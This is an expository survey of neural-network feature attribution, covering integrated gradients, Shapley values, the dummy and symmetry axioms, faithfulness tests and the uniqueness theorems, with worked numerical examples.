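# Invariance and symmetry requirements as tests of whether explanations track the model

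## What an attribution is and what it means for it to track a model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the training examples. An image classifier takes pixel values and outputs a score for each label. A language model takes text and outputs a score for each possible next word. Reading the weights does not reveal why a particular photograph got the label "cow", so researchers compute explanations after training. A very common kind is the feature attribution, which divides credit for a single output among the input features (pixels, words or table columns) by giving each one a score.

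There are dozens of methods for computing such lists, and they disagree a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. One response is to set requirements that any sound attribution must meet. A feature the network doesn't use should get no credit, interchangeable features should get equal credit, and two networks that compute the same function should get the same explanation. Whether an attribution that meets these requirements also tracks the model depends partly on what "the model" means.

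### Function, implementation, explanation

A function is a rule that pairs each input with an output, such as $F(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+2x_2+5$. An implementation is what carries out the rule, which in a network means the weights, the hidden units (intermediate quantities that the network computes) and the connections. One network might compute $F$ in a single step, while another might first compute $h=6x_1+4x_2$ in a hidden unit, then halve $h$ and add 5. Their outputs are equal for all inputs, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish them. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls such networks functionally equivalent.

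An explanation can describe the function a network computes or how the network computes it. "The output rises by 3 for each unit of $x_1$" describes the function, and it is true of both networks. "All the information about the input passes through $h$" describes how the function is computed, and it is false of the network that has no $h$.

### Attributions and baselines

To credit a pixel with raising the score for "cow", we have to compare the input with a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of signal. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for image networks. For text, they use an all-zero embedding vector, where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network. We denote the input by $x$ and the baseline by $x'$.

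The simplest score is the gradient,

$$\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ moves a tiny amount and everything else stays put. It needs no baseline.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance the feature travelled:

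$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(z(t)\big)\,dt,\qquad z(t)=(1-t)\,x'+t\,x .$$

Here $z(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line from the baseline ($t=0$) to the input ($t=1$). In practice, one averages the gradient over 20 to 300 points on the line.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among players. The features become the players. For a set $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the output when the features in $S$ have their input values and all others have their baseline values. Switch the features from baseline to input one at a time, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ switches, and average that change over every possible order:

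$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

We can compute all three for the linear function above, with input $x=(2,5)$ and baseline $x'=(0,1)$. The output is 21 at the input and 7 at the baseline. The gradient is $(3,2)$ everywhere. Integrated gradients gives $2\times3=6$ to feature 1 and $4\times2=8$ to feature 2. The Shapley value also uses the outputs at two mixed inputs, $F(2,1)=13$ and $F(0,5)=15$. Feature 1 adds $13-7=6$ if it switches from its baseline value to its input value before feature 2 does, and $21-15=6$ if it switches after, so its average is 6. Feature 2 adds $15-7=8$ if it switches first and $21-13=8$ if it switches second, so its average is 8.

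| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Shapley value | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The output rose by 14 between baseline and input, and the last two methods hand out exactly 14. This property is completeness. For an attribution with scores $a_1,\dots,a_n$ it requires

$$\sum_i a_i = F(x)-F(x').$$

Integrated gradients satisfies this requirement by the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slope along the line gives the total change. The Shapley value satisfies it because the step-by-step changes in every order add up to the total change. The gradient measures only steepness, not how far each feature moved, so it does not satisfy the requirement and here ranks the features in the opposite order.

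Attribution methods that share a baseline mostly give the same attributions for a linear function. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) gives a feature's Shapley value in a linear model with independent features as its weight times the difference between its value and its mean, so the mean serves as the baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that three requirements, including completeness, are enough to make gradient times input the only possible attribution for a linear model.

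Attribution becomes harder when the function is nonlinear. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, although the feature accounts for the entire output. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of 0, gives it 1. The baseline also starts to matter in a less obvious way. For the product $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, Sarpong and Commey calculate that integrated gradients gives each feature ½ from the baseline $(0,0)$, but gives 0 and 1 from the baseline $(1,0)$. Both results are correct, because each explains the change in output from a different baseline.

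Three more methods come up often. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the gradients of a class score at an image network's final convolutional layer to weight that layer's feature maps, producing a coarse heat map of important regions. Bach, Binder and colleagues presented layer-wise relevance propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). It starts with the output score and passes it back layer by layer, splitting it at each step so that the total stays the same. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) presents DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the features. All three methods work through the network's layers, whereas the gradient, integrated gradients and the Shapley value depend only on $F$.

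### Faithfulness as a prediction about interventions

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. This is hard to check directly because nobody has an independent record of that reasoning. Researchers can instead intervene by changing part of the input or network and compare the resulting output with what the explanation implies. Faithfulness is then the degree to which an explanation predicts how changing the parts it names affects the output.

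*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) states this as two conditions. First, the change that the attribution predicts, $\hat\Delta$, must lie within a tolerance $\xi$ of the observed change $\Delta$, so that $|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\le\xi$. Second, the intervention must belong to a family that the model's training covered, because otherwise the observed change may only reflect how the network extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs.

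The linear example passes with a tolerance of zero, because returning feature 2 to its baseline lowers the output from 21 to 13, exactly the 8 in the table. The product can't pass with zero tolerance. At $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, removing either feature lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both, but two scores can't each equal 1 and also sum to 1. Even a perfectly computed attribution will therefore mispredict some interventions on a function with interactions. This is one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg do.

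*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the standard tests for images, the deletion and insertion curves. The deletion test removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. A good ranking makes the probability drop early, so a small area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from an empty canvas and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Both curves use only the ranking, so doubling every score would change neither.

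"Removing" a pixel means replacing it with something else, and the choice of replacement can affect the score. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may label an oval patch on a plain canvas a balloon, so they insert pixels into a blurred copy of the image. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. A score may also drop simply because the network was not trained on images altered this way, which was part of why Sundararajan and colleagues turned from empirical tests to axioms. Madsen and colleagues address this problem by training their language model on masked text, so that a missing word is a familiar input.

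Two measures of faithfulness can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The paper sorts eight measures by what they test. Some test whether the scores match the size of the effects. Infidelity, for example, is the average squared gap between predicted and observed changes. Others test whether disturbing the top features changes the output, and still others test whether the top features alone are enough to preserve it. Suppose a film review contains "terrible" twice and either occurrence is enough for a negative verdict. An explanation that names one occurrence does well if the test keeps only that word and badly if the test deletes it. A claim that one method is "more faithful" than another is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

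### Interventions inside the network

The same reasoning applies to internal components. Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, usually zero or the component's average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. When a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations encode the landmark, the language of the sentence and the fact that a location comes next. Either kind of ablation may remove all of this information at once.

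Activation patching changes one thing and controls for the rest. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, we run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations, then run it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting a single component's activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. If the output doesn't change, the information may be elsewhere.

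"May" is needed because the direction of copying matters. Copying an activation from a run without the behaviour into a run with it tests whether the component is necessary, while the reverse copy tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If the output requires both A and B, breaking A removes the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. If either one is enough, the behaviour survives when A is broken, and restoring A fully restores it. Redundancy of the second kind occurs in real networks. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active when researchers disable the usual ones, and they cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

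A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a given behaviour. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores this as

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C,x)-m(\varnothing,x)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M,x)-m(\varnothing,x)]},$$

where $m$ measures performance on the task, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit set to its average activation, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means full recovery. This establishes what the circuit can support. As *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out, it does not establish how much the intact model depends on the circuit, since other components may compensate when the circuit is gone. For that one has to ablate the circuit itself.

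### Faithful, plausible, consistent

People naturally judge an explanation by whether it looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg call this plausibility and argue that faithfulness tests should exclude it entirely, because if humans could tell how the model reasoned, they would not need the explanation. In the standard example, from Petsiuk and colleagues, a network may recognise cows by the grass. A heat map that marks the grass is then faithful, even though it looks wrong. A map that outlines the cow looks right but is misleading, and it would still pass the pointing game, a common test that counts a hit when the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that a human drew around the object.

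Usefulness also doesn't show that an explanation tracks the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights but would learn nothing about how the model reached its answers.

Consistency is agreement among explanations across inputs, methods or models. Faithfulness should produce some consistency, because the same computation should receive the same explanation. But explanations can be consistent without being faithful at all. For example, a procedure could return the same heat map, bright in the centre and dark at the edges, for every photograph and every network. Its explanations would agree perfectly, and many would look plausible because photographers tend to centre their subjects.

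### Staying the same and changing

There are therefore two kinds of test for an explanation. An invariance test makes an irrelevant change, such as rewriting the weights without altering the function, and checks that the explanation stays the same. A responsiveness test makes a relevant change, such as replacing the trained weights with random ones, and checks that the explanation changes too. Jacovi and Goldberg ask for both properties, so that similar decisions get similar interpretations and dissimilar decisions get dissimilar ones. The fixed heat map passes every invariance test but fails every responsiveness test, and a generator of random noise does the reverse, so passing only one kind of test means little.

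Which changes count as irrelevant depends on the claim. Rewriting the weights while preserving the function should not change a feature attribution, but it may well change which circuit computes the output.

Several requirements in attribution theory are invariance requirements, and a developer can train for them by adding a loss term that penalizes attributions for violating them. Training will then tend to reduce the violations. The central question is whether training explanations to stay the same when nothing relevant changes also makes them more faithful. The model may have come to compute its answers differently, with its explanations changing to match. Or the explanations may have become more alike without getting better at predicting the effects of interventions, a result we can call cosmetic consistency.

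## No credit for features the model ignores

If a network's output never depends on a feature, that feature should get a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call this requirement Sensitivity(b), and later papers often call it dummy. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an exact definition. Feature $i$ is a dummy of the function $f$ if

$$f(a,\,x_{-i}) = f(b,\,x_{-i})$$

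for any two values $a$ and $b$ of the feature and all values $x_{-i}$ of the other features. An attribution method satisfies the requirement if every dummy feature gets zero on every input.

A companion requirement, Sensitivity(a), rules out the opposite mistake of giving no credit to a feature that affects the output. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature must get a nonzero score.

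The gradient satisfies dummy, because the slope is zero for any feature that never changes the function's output. But it fails Sensitivity(a) on a one-feature network from Sundararajan and colleagues, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. The output rises from 0 at the baseline $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat, so the slope at the input $x=2$ is 0 even though the output has changed. Integrated gradients passes because it averages the slope along the path from baseline to input. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. The method always satisfies Sensitivity(a), because when only one feature differs from the baseline, the others get zero and, by completeness, that feature gets the whole change in output.

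Deconvolutional networks and guided back-propagation, two older heat-map methods, fail for much the same reason as the gradient. They pass credit back through a ReLU only if it is active at the input, and this one is inactive at $x=2$.

The gradient's zero still correctly describes tiny changes near $x=2$. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish functions that are insensitive to a feature everywhere, those that are insensitive in a neighbourhood of the input, and those whose slope is merely zero at the input. Dummy concerns only the first kind. It requires an unused feature to score zero, but a zero score doesn't prove that the feature is unused.

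### Three meanings of "ignores"

So far, "ignores" has meant that the function never depends on the feature. We can call such a feature unused. People also use "ignores" in two looser ways.

A model can rely on a feature that is redundant, meaning that on realistic inputs the other features already determine the output. Suppose a table lists temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a model uses only the Celsius column. That column is redundant because anyone could work out every prediction from the Fahrenheit column.

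A feature can also be unneeded for one prediction, because the values of other features guarantee the result. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give the Boolean function "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or (not $x_1$ and $x_3$)", where $x_1$ selects which of the other two features becomes the output. At the input $(1,0,1)$ it selects $x_2$, so the output is 0 whatever $x_3$ is. The function still uses $x_3$, which decides the output whenever $x_1=0$, but this prediction doesn't need it.

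Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature is redundant exactly when it is unused, provided that the output is a sufficiently smooth function of the features and each feature can still vary over a range once the others are known. Duplicated features break the second condition. In their example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and the function is $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$, so each feature is redundant given the other, but the function uses both.

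Suppose two features carry the same information and together produce the entire output. A rule that gave zero to every redundant feature would give zero to both, which contradicts completeness, the requirement that a method hand out all the credit. A method that satisfies completeness therefore can't give a feature zero just because it is redundant, but it can share credit among features that carry the same information. The main dispute about how to apply Shapley values to models is whether it should.

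### Breaking or respecting correlations

The Shapley value requires an output for each set of features that are "present", so we have to decide what happens to the absent ones. Instead of setting them to a single baseline, researchers often average the output over the data. The scores then add up to the gap between this output and the average output. There are two common ways to average:

- Interventional Shapley values draw the absent features from the data without regard to the values of the present ones, which breaks any correlation between the two groups.
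- Conditional Shapley values average only over cases that match the present features, which respects the correlation.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with two binary features that are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The function is $f=x_1$. The average outputs at the input $(1,1)$ are as follows.

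| Features present | Interventional average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. If we know that $x_2=1$ and respect the correlation, then $x_1$ must also be 1, and so must the output. Feature 2 therefore adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its conditional Shapley value is 0.25. Feature 1 has the same value. The interventional values are 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. The conditional version therefore gives half the credit to a feature that the function never uses.

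This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which the Shapley value satisfies. Janzing and colleagues, and Sundararajan and Najmi, both explain that Shapley's theorem applies to the game, meaning the table of average outputs. Feature 2 is a dummy in $f$ but not in the conditional game. Shapley's axioms carry over to the model only if the way of building the game preserves them.

The problem also occurs in ordinary data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a sparse linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features of 442 patients. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to the seven features whose coefficients were zero, whereas Shapley values with a fixed baseline gave them none. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data was enough to make the conditional scores equal for all ten features. When every value in an input is unique in the data, knowing any one feature leaves only that patient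 to average over. The first feature in any ordering therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the orderings gives every feature the same score.

The case for interventional values is that they describe what the algorithm does with its inputs. Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's properties from the numbers entered into a program. It may be impossible to change one property without changing the other, but anyone can enter $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$. Setting inputs this way does not change the distribution of the others, so the expected output is exactly the interventional average. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the SHAP software, defined its scores with conditional averages and used interventional ones as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the scores should have been defined with interventional averages.

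The case for conditional values begins with the fact that interventional values depend on inputs that never occur in the data, in this example $f(1,0)$ and $f(0,1)$. Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that mixed inputs like these may look nothing like the training examples and may produce artifacts. Training doesn't determine the model's outputs on them either, since $f=x_1$ and $f=x_2$ agree on every real case and so fit the data equally well. Interventional values are nevertheless $(0.5,0)$ for the first function and $(0,0.5)$ for the second, while conditional values are $(0.25,0.25)$ for both. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) supports equal credit for a different reason, interpreting the symmetry axiom as requiring equal attribution to features that are "identically informative" of the prediction.

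Which version is right depends on the question, as fairness audits show. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine an auditor who requires that a model not use a certain attribute. The model doesn't use it, but conditional Shapley values give it credit anyway, so the auditor wrongly concludes that the model is sensitive to it. Suppose instead that the auditor wants demographic parity, which Raskutti and colleagues describe as statistical independence between the prediction and the protected attribute. If $x_2$ is the protected attribute in the example, then $f=x_1$ never uses it but still gives the two groups opposite predictions every time. The interventional score of zero is correct, but it would be dangerous to take it as evidence of demographic parity.

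*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes an intermediate approach that uses the causal relations between features in the world. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, then setting $x_2$ to 1 also sets $x_1$ to 1, and each feature gets 0.25. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ instead, setting $x_2$ doesn't change $x_1$, and feature 1 gets 0.5 while feature 2 gets 0. This approach requires knowing the causal structure. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes another intermediate approach, which weakens the dummy axiom so that a feature must get zero only if neither the model nor the probability density of the data depends on it. Feature 2 could then get some credit, because the density depends on it.

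Interventional values are better suited to the narrower question of whether an explanation tracks the function. Changing $x_2$ from 1 to 0 while holding $x_1$ fixed leaves the output at 1, which is what a score of zero for $x_2$ implies, unlike a score of 0.25. However, $(1,0)$ is an unfamiliar input, so a real network's response to it may only reflect extrapolation, a weakness all such tests share.

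### The argument from irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva make a more radical criticism, which applies even if all features are independent and the interventional and conditional versions agree. It has three premises:

1. A measure of importance should give zero to features that have no influence on a prediction, and something to those that have.
2. A feature influences a prediction only if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction.
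3. Exact Shapley values often give credit to features outside all such sets, and sometimes give none to features inside them.

They conclude that Shapley values mislead people about importance, and that software which approximates them can't be trusted to do better.

The second premise contains their definition of relevance. An abductive explanation of a prediction $f(x)$ is a set $A$ of features such that

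$$f(z)=f(x)\ \text{ for every input } z \text{ with } z_i=x_i \text{ for all } i\in A,$$

and no smaller subset of $A$ has this property. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature is thus unneeded in a strong sense. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, point out that any sufficient set containing an irrelevant feature remains sufficient without it, so Occam's razor tells us to leave it out. They add a second defence in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). If we look for the smallest set of features to change in order to flip the prediction, that set never includes an irrelevant feature.

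For the third premise, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses a decision tree with four binary features. It outputs 1 if $x_1=0$ and exactly one of $x_2,x_3,x_4$ is 1, and otherwise outputs 0. For the input $(0,0,0,0)$, fixing $x_2,x_3,x_4$ at 0 guarantees the output 0 whatever $x_1$ is. This is the only minimal set of features that guarantees the output, so feature 1 is irrelevant and the other three are relevant. But when all 16 inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are 0.1719 for feature 1 and −0.1198 for each of the others, so the irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value.

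Cases this extreme are uncommon. The same paper checks all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables. In 1.9% of them, an irrelevant feature gets the largest score on at least one input. This happens in 1,664 of more than a million pairs of function and input. Milder failures are much more common. In 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature gets some credit on at least one input, and in 62%, an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that such functions exist for arbitrarily many features. Huang and Marques-Silva found the wrong ranking on 151 of the 768 possible inputs to a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis.

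### Is it the same kind of relevance?

One reply is that Shapley values and abductive explanations measure different things. Feature 1 of the four-feature tree is not a dummy, because at $(0,1,0,0)$ changing $x_1$ from 0 to 1 changes the output from 1 to 0. Learning that $x_1=0$ also doubles the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8. The feature's positive score reflects this increase, which the other three features then outweigh. Under the uniform distribution used in these examples, a feature the model ignores always gets a score of exactly zero, so none of the cases counted above violates the dummy axiom.

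Huang and Marques-Silva reject this reply. They can construct classifiers in which the only feature that matters for a prediction gets a score of zero, while features that play no role in explaining or changing it get credit. They see no way to interpret such scores without misleading a human decision-maker. They also note that earlier advocates of Shapley values promised zero contribution for features with no "influence" but never defined the word, and they argue that the promise is false under its ordinary meaning. By their account, switching to a fixed baseline doesn't solve these problems, which were far more frequent with a baseline in their initial experiments on Boolean classifiers.

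The reply is a successful defence of the axiom but only a partial defence of the scores. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example with two binary features. The output is 1 whenever $x_1=1$. If $x_1=0$, it is −½ when $x_2=0$ and 3/2 when $x_2=1$. At the input $(1,1)$, feature 1 alone guarantees the output. Yet feature 2 gets a Shapley value of ¼ and feature 1 gets 0, because learning $x_1=1$ raises the average output by ¼ if $x_2$ is unknown and lowers it by ¼ if $x_2$ is known.

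Setting $x_2$ alone to 0 does not change the output, while setting $x_1$ alone to 0 raises it by ½. Anyone who used the scores to predict these two effects would get both wrong. The scores are correct averages over the whole function, but people usually use them to explain individual inputs, and they are a poor guide to this one.

### Repairing the score

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula and change the game. Instead of the average output, they define

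$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They prove that a feature's Shapley value in this game is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the two-feature example the scores become 1 and 0. In the four-feature tree, feature 1 gets 0 and each of the others gets ⅓.

The repaired scores are never negative and always sum to 1, so they no longer show which way a feature pushes the output or by how much. They also ignore correlation between features, because "guarantees" means on every possible input, including combinations of features that never occur together. For certain restricted Boolean circuits there are fast algorithms for ordinary Shapley values, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the repaired ones is NP-hard, so no fast general algorithm exists unless P equals NP. *Axiomatic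 Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) takes a related approach, building importance scores directly from the abductive explanations, which are themselves intractable to compute for most common models.

A variant that takes less computation replaces the model with a yes-or-no function that checks whether the prediction is the same as for the input being explained, then runs the standard SHAP software on that function. On six small decision trees, the standard software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the variant never did. The variant isn't guaranteed to prevent such errors, because when a Boolean classifier predicts 1, the yes-or-no function is identical to the classifier and the exact scores don't change.

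## Equal credit for interchangeable features, and the uniqueness theorems

The dummy axiom covers features that the function never uses, and symmetry covers features that it uses in the same way. Two features are symmetric in a function $F$ if swapping their values never changes the output, so that $F(x_1,x_2)=F(x_2,x_1)$ for all values. An attribution method preserves symmetry if it gives two such features equal scores whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. For example, in a model that outputs $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_1+x_2+\dots)$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ must get the same score if both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

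The equal-values condition is essential. The two features in $x_1+x_2$ play the same role, but at the input $(2,5)$ with a zero baseline, the sensible scores are 2 and 5.

Linearity requires that if a network computes $af_1+bf_2$, its attributions are $a$ times the attributions for $f_1$ plus $b$ times those for $f_2$. A model that averages the outputs of two others must therefore have the average of their attributions.

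Each of these requirements looks modest, but several theorems show that a handful of them leave only one possible method.

### Why anyone wanted axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of left it unclear whether a bad result came from the altered data, the model or the attribution method.

Axioms address only the method, one of the three sources, but a proof that a method satisfies them holds for every model and dataset. A uniqueness theorem also shows that, among the methods it considers, only one satisfies the axioms, so anyone who accepts the axioms has no other choice within that group. How persuasive this is depends on whether the axioms are compelling and which methods the theorem considers.

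### Paths from the baseline to the input

Integrated gradients follows the straight line from baseline to input, but we could add up the slopes along any other path $\gamma(t)$ that starts at $x'$ and ends at $x$:

$$A_i^{\gamma}=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\,dt .$$

Each choice of path gives a different path method. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates this with the product $x_1x_2$ and paths from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Feature 1 gets the area under the path and feature 2 the area above it. The straight line cuts the square in half, so each feature gets ½. A path that runs along the bottom edge and then up the right-hand side has no area under it, so feature 1 gets 0 and feature 2 gets 1.

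The main theorem about path methods comes from economics, where the problem is to divide a project's cost among the people whose demands it serves. Eric Friedman proved in 2004 that a rule with non-negative shares satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an average over monotone paths, along which each feature's value moves in only one direction. The weights in the average can't depend on the cost function.

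In outline, the proof starts with two functions that have the same slope in feature $i$ everywhere. Their difference doesn't depend on $i$, so dummy gives $i$ a score of zero for it, and by linearity $i$ gets the same score for both functions. The score therefore depends only on the slope in $i$. Because it is also linear and never negative, it must be a weighted total of that slope over the points between baseline and input. Completeness requires the weights for the different features to form a flow from the baseline to the input. This flow never runs backwards, so it splits into monotone paths.

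Sundararajan and colleagues then claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Suppose two symmetric features start equal and end equal, but feature 1 lags behind feature 2 for part of the path. We can build a symmetric function that behaves like a product on that stretch and is constant before and after it. The slope of a product with respect to each feature is the other feature's value, so the lagging feature has the steeper slope and gets more credit. Only a path that keeps the two features equal throughout avoids this unequal credit.

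### Shapley's theorem

Shapley's version of symmetry applies to the game $v$. It requires equal credit for players $i$ and $j$ if they are interchangeable, meaning that $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every group $S$ that contains neither of them. Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing the payoff that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and this form of symmetry for all games.

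The proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, uses unanimity games. In the unanimity game for a group $T$, the payoff is 1 if all members of $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ score 0 by the dummy axiom, and each member scores $1/|T|$ by symmetry and completeness. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, so linearity determines the scores for every other game.

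For $F=3x_1+4x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, feature 1 alone produces 3, feature 2 alone produces 0, and together they produce 7. This game is 3 times the unanimity game for feature 1 plus 4 times the unanimity game for the pair. Splitting the 4 equally gives feature 1 a total of $3+2=5$ and feature 2 a total of 2.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can each be unique because their uniqueness theorems cover different sets of methods. The claim about integrated gradients covers methods that use a single path, which excludes the Shapley value because it averages $n!$ paths, one for each order of switching the features from baseline to input values. Shapley's theorem covers rules that use only the model's outputs at points where each feature has either its input value or its baseline value, which excludes integrated gradients because it uses points in between.

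### One function, two answers

Sundararajan and colleagues show the difference with $F=\min(x_1,x_2)$, baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. The output rises from 0 to 1.

On the straight line, the features are $t$ and $3t$, so $x_1$ is always the smaller one. The slope is 1 in $x_1$ and 0 in $x_2$, so integrated gradients gives $(1\times1,\;3\times0)=(1,0)$. Because $F(1,0)=F(0,3)=0$, neither feature raises the output alone, and the Shapley value gives each ½.

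Both methods respect symmetry in the function. That requirement applies only when the features have equal values, so it does not apply here, where the function is symmetric but the inputs are 1 and 3. Shapley's symmetry axiom still requires equal credit, because each feature alone produces 0, which makes the game symmetric between them.

Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective", and interventions give evidence for both. Lowering $x_2$ from 3 to 2 changes nothing, while lowering $x_1$ from 1 to ½ halves the output, which favours integrated gradients. But returning either feature to its baseline lowers the output by 1, which favours equal scores.

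The same thing happens with a more extreme function from *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023). For $x_1^{100}x_2$ at $(2,2)$ with a zero baseline, the Shapley value splits the output equally, while integrated gradients gives 100/101 of it to $x_1$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the equal split naive. That criticism holds for small changes, since a 1% cut in $x_1$ lowers the output by 63% and a 1% cut in $x_2$ lowers it by 1%. But setting either feature to zero removes the entire output, which fits an equal split.

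### What later work corrected

The original claims about integrated gradients were too strong. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that Friedman's theorem doesn't carry over directly to deep networks. In cost-sharing, extra demand never lowers the total cost, so nobody's share is negative, and the ban on negative shares excludes paths that double back. A classifier's score can fall when a pixel gets brighter, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, and the ban can't be used to exclude those paths.

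For example, suppose the function is again $x_1x_2$ and the path goes once anticlockwise around the unit square, then along the bottom and up the right-hand side to $(1,1)$. The scores are −1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. This path method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy, but it gives a negative score for a function that never decreases, and no average over monotone paths can do that. So the claim that only such averages satisfy the axioms is false for networks. Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap in a later uniqueness proof by Sundararajan and Najmi.

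Their repair adds a requirement called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores if the output never falls when any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value. To prove the theorem for a smooth function that sometimes decreases, they add a linear function steep enough to stop it decreasing, apply Friedman's theorem to the sum, and subtract the linear function's attributions. They also extend the result to ReLU networks, provided the paths don't run along the kinks, where slopes are undefined.

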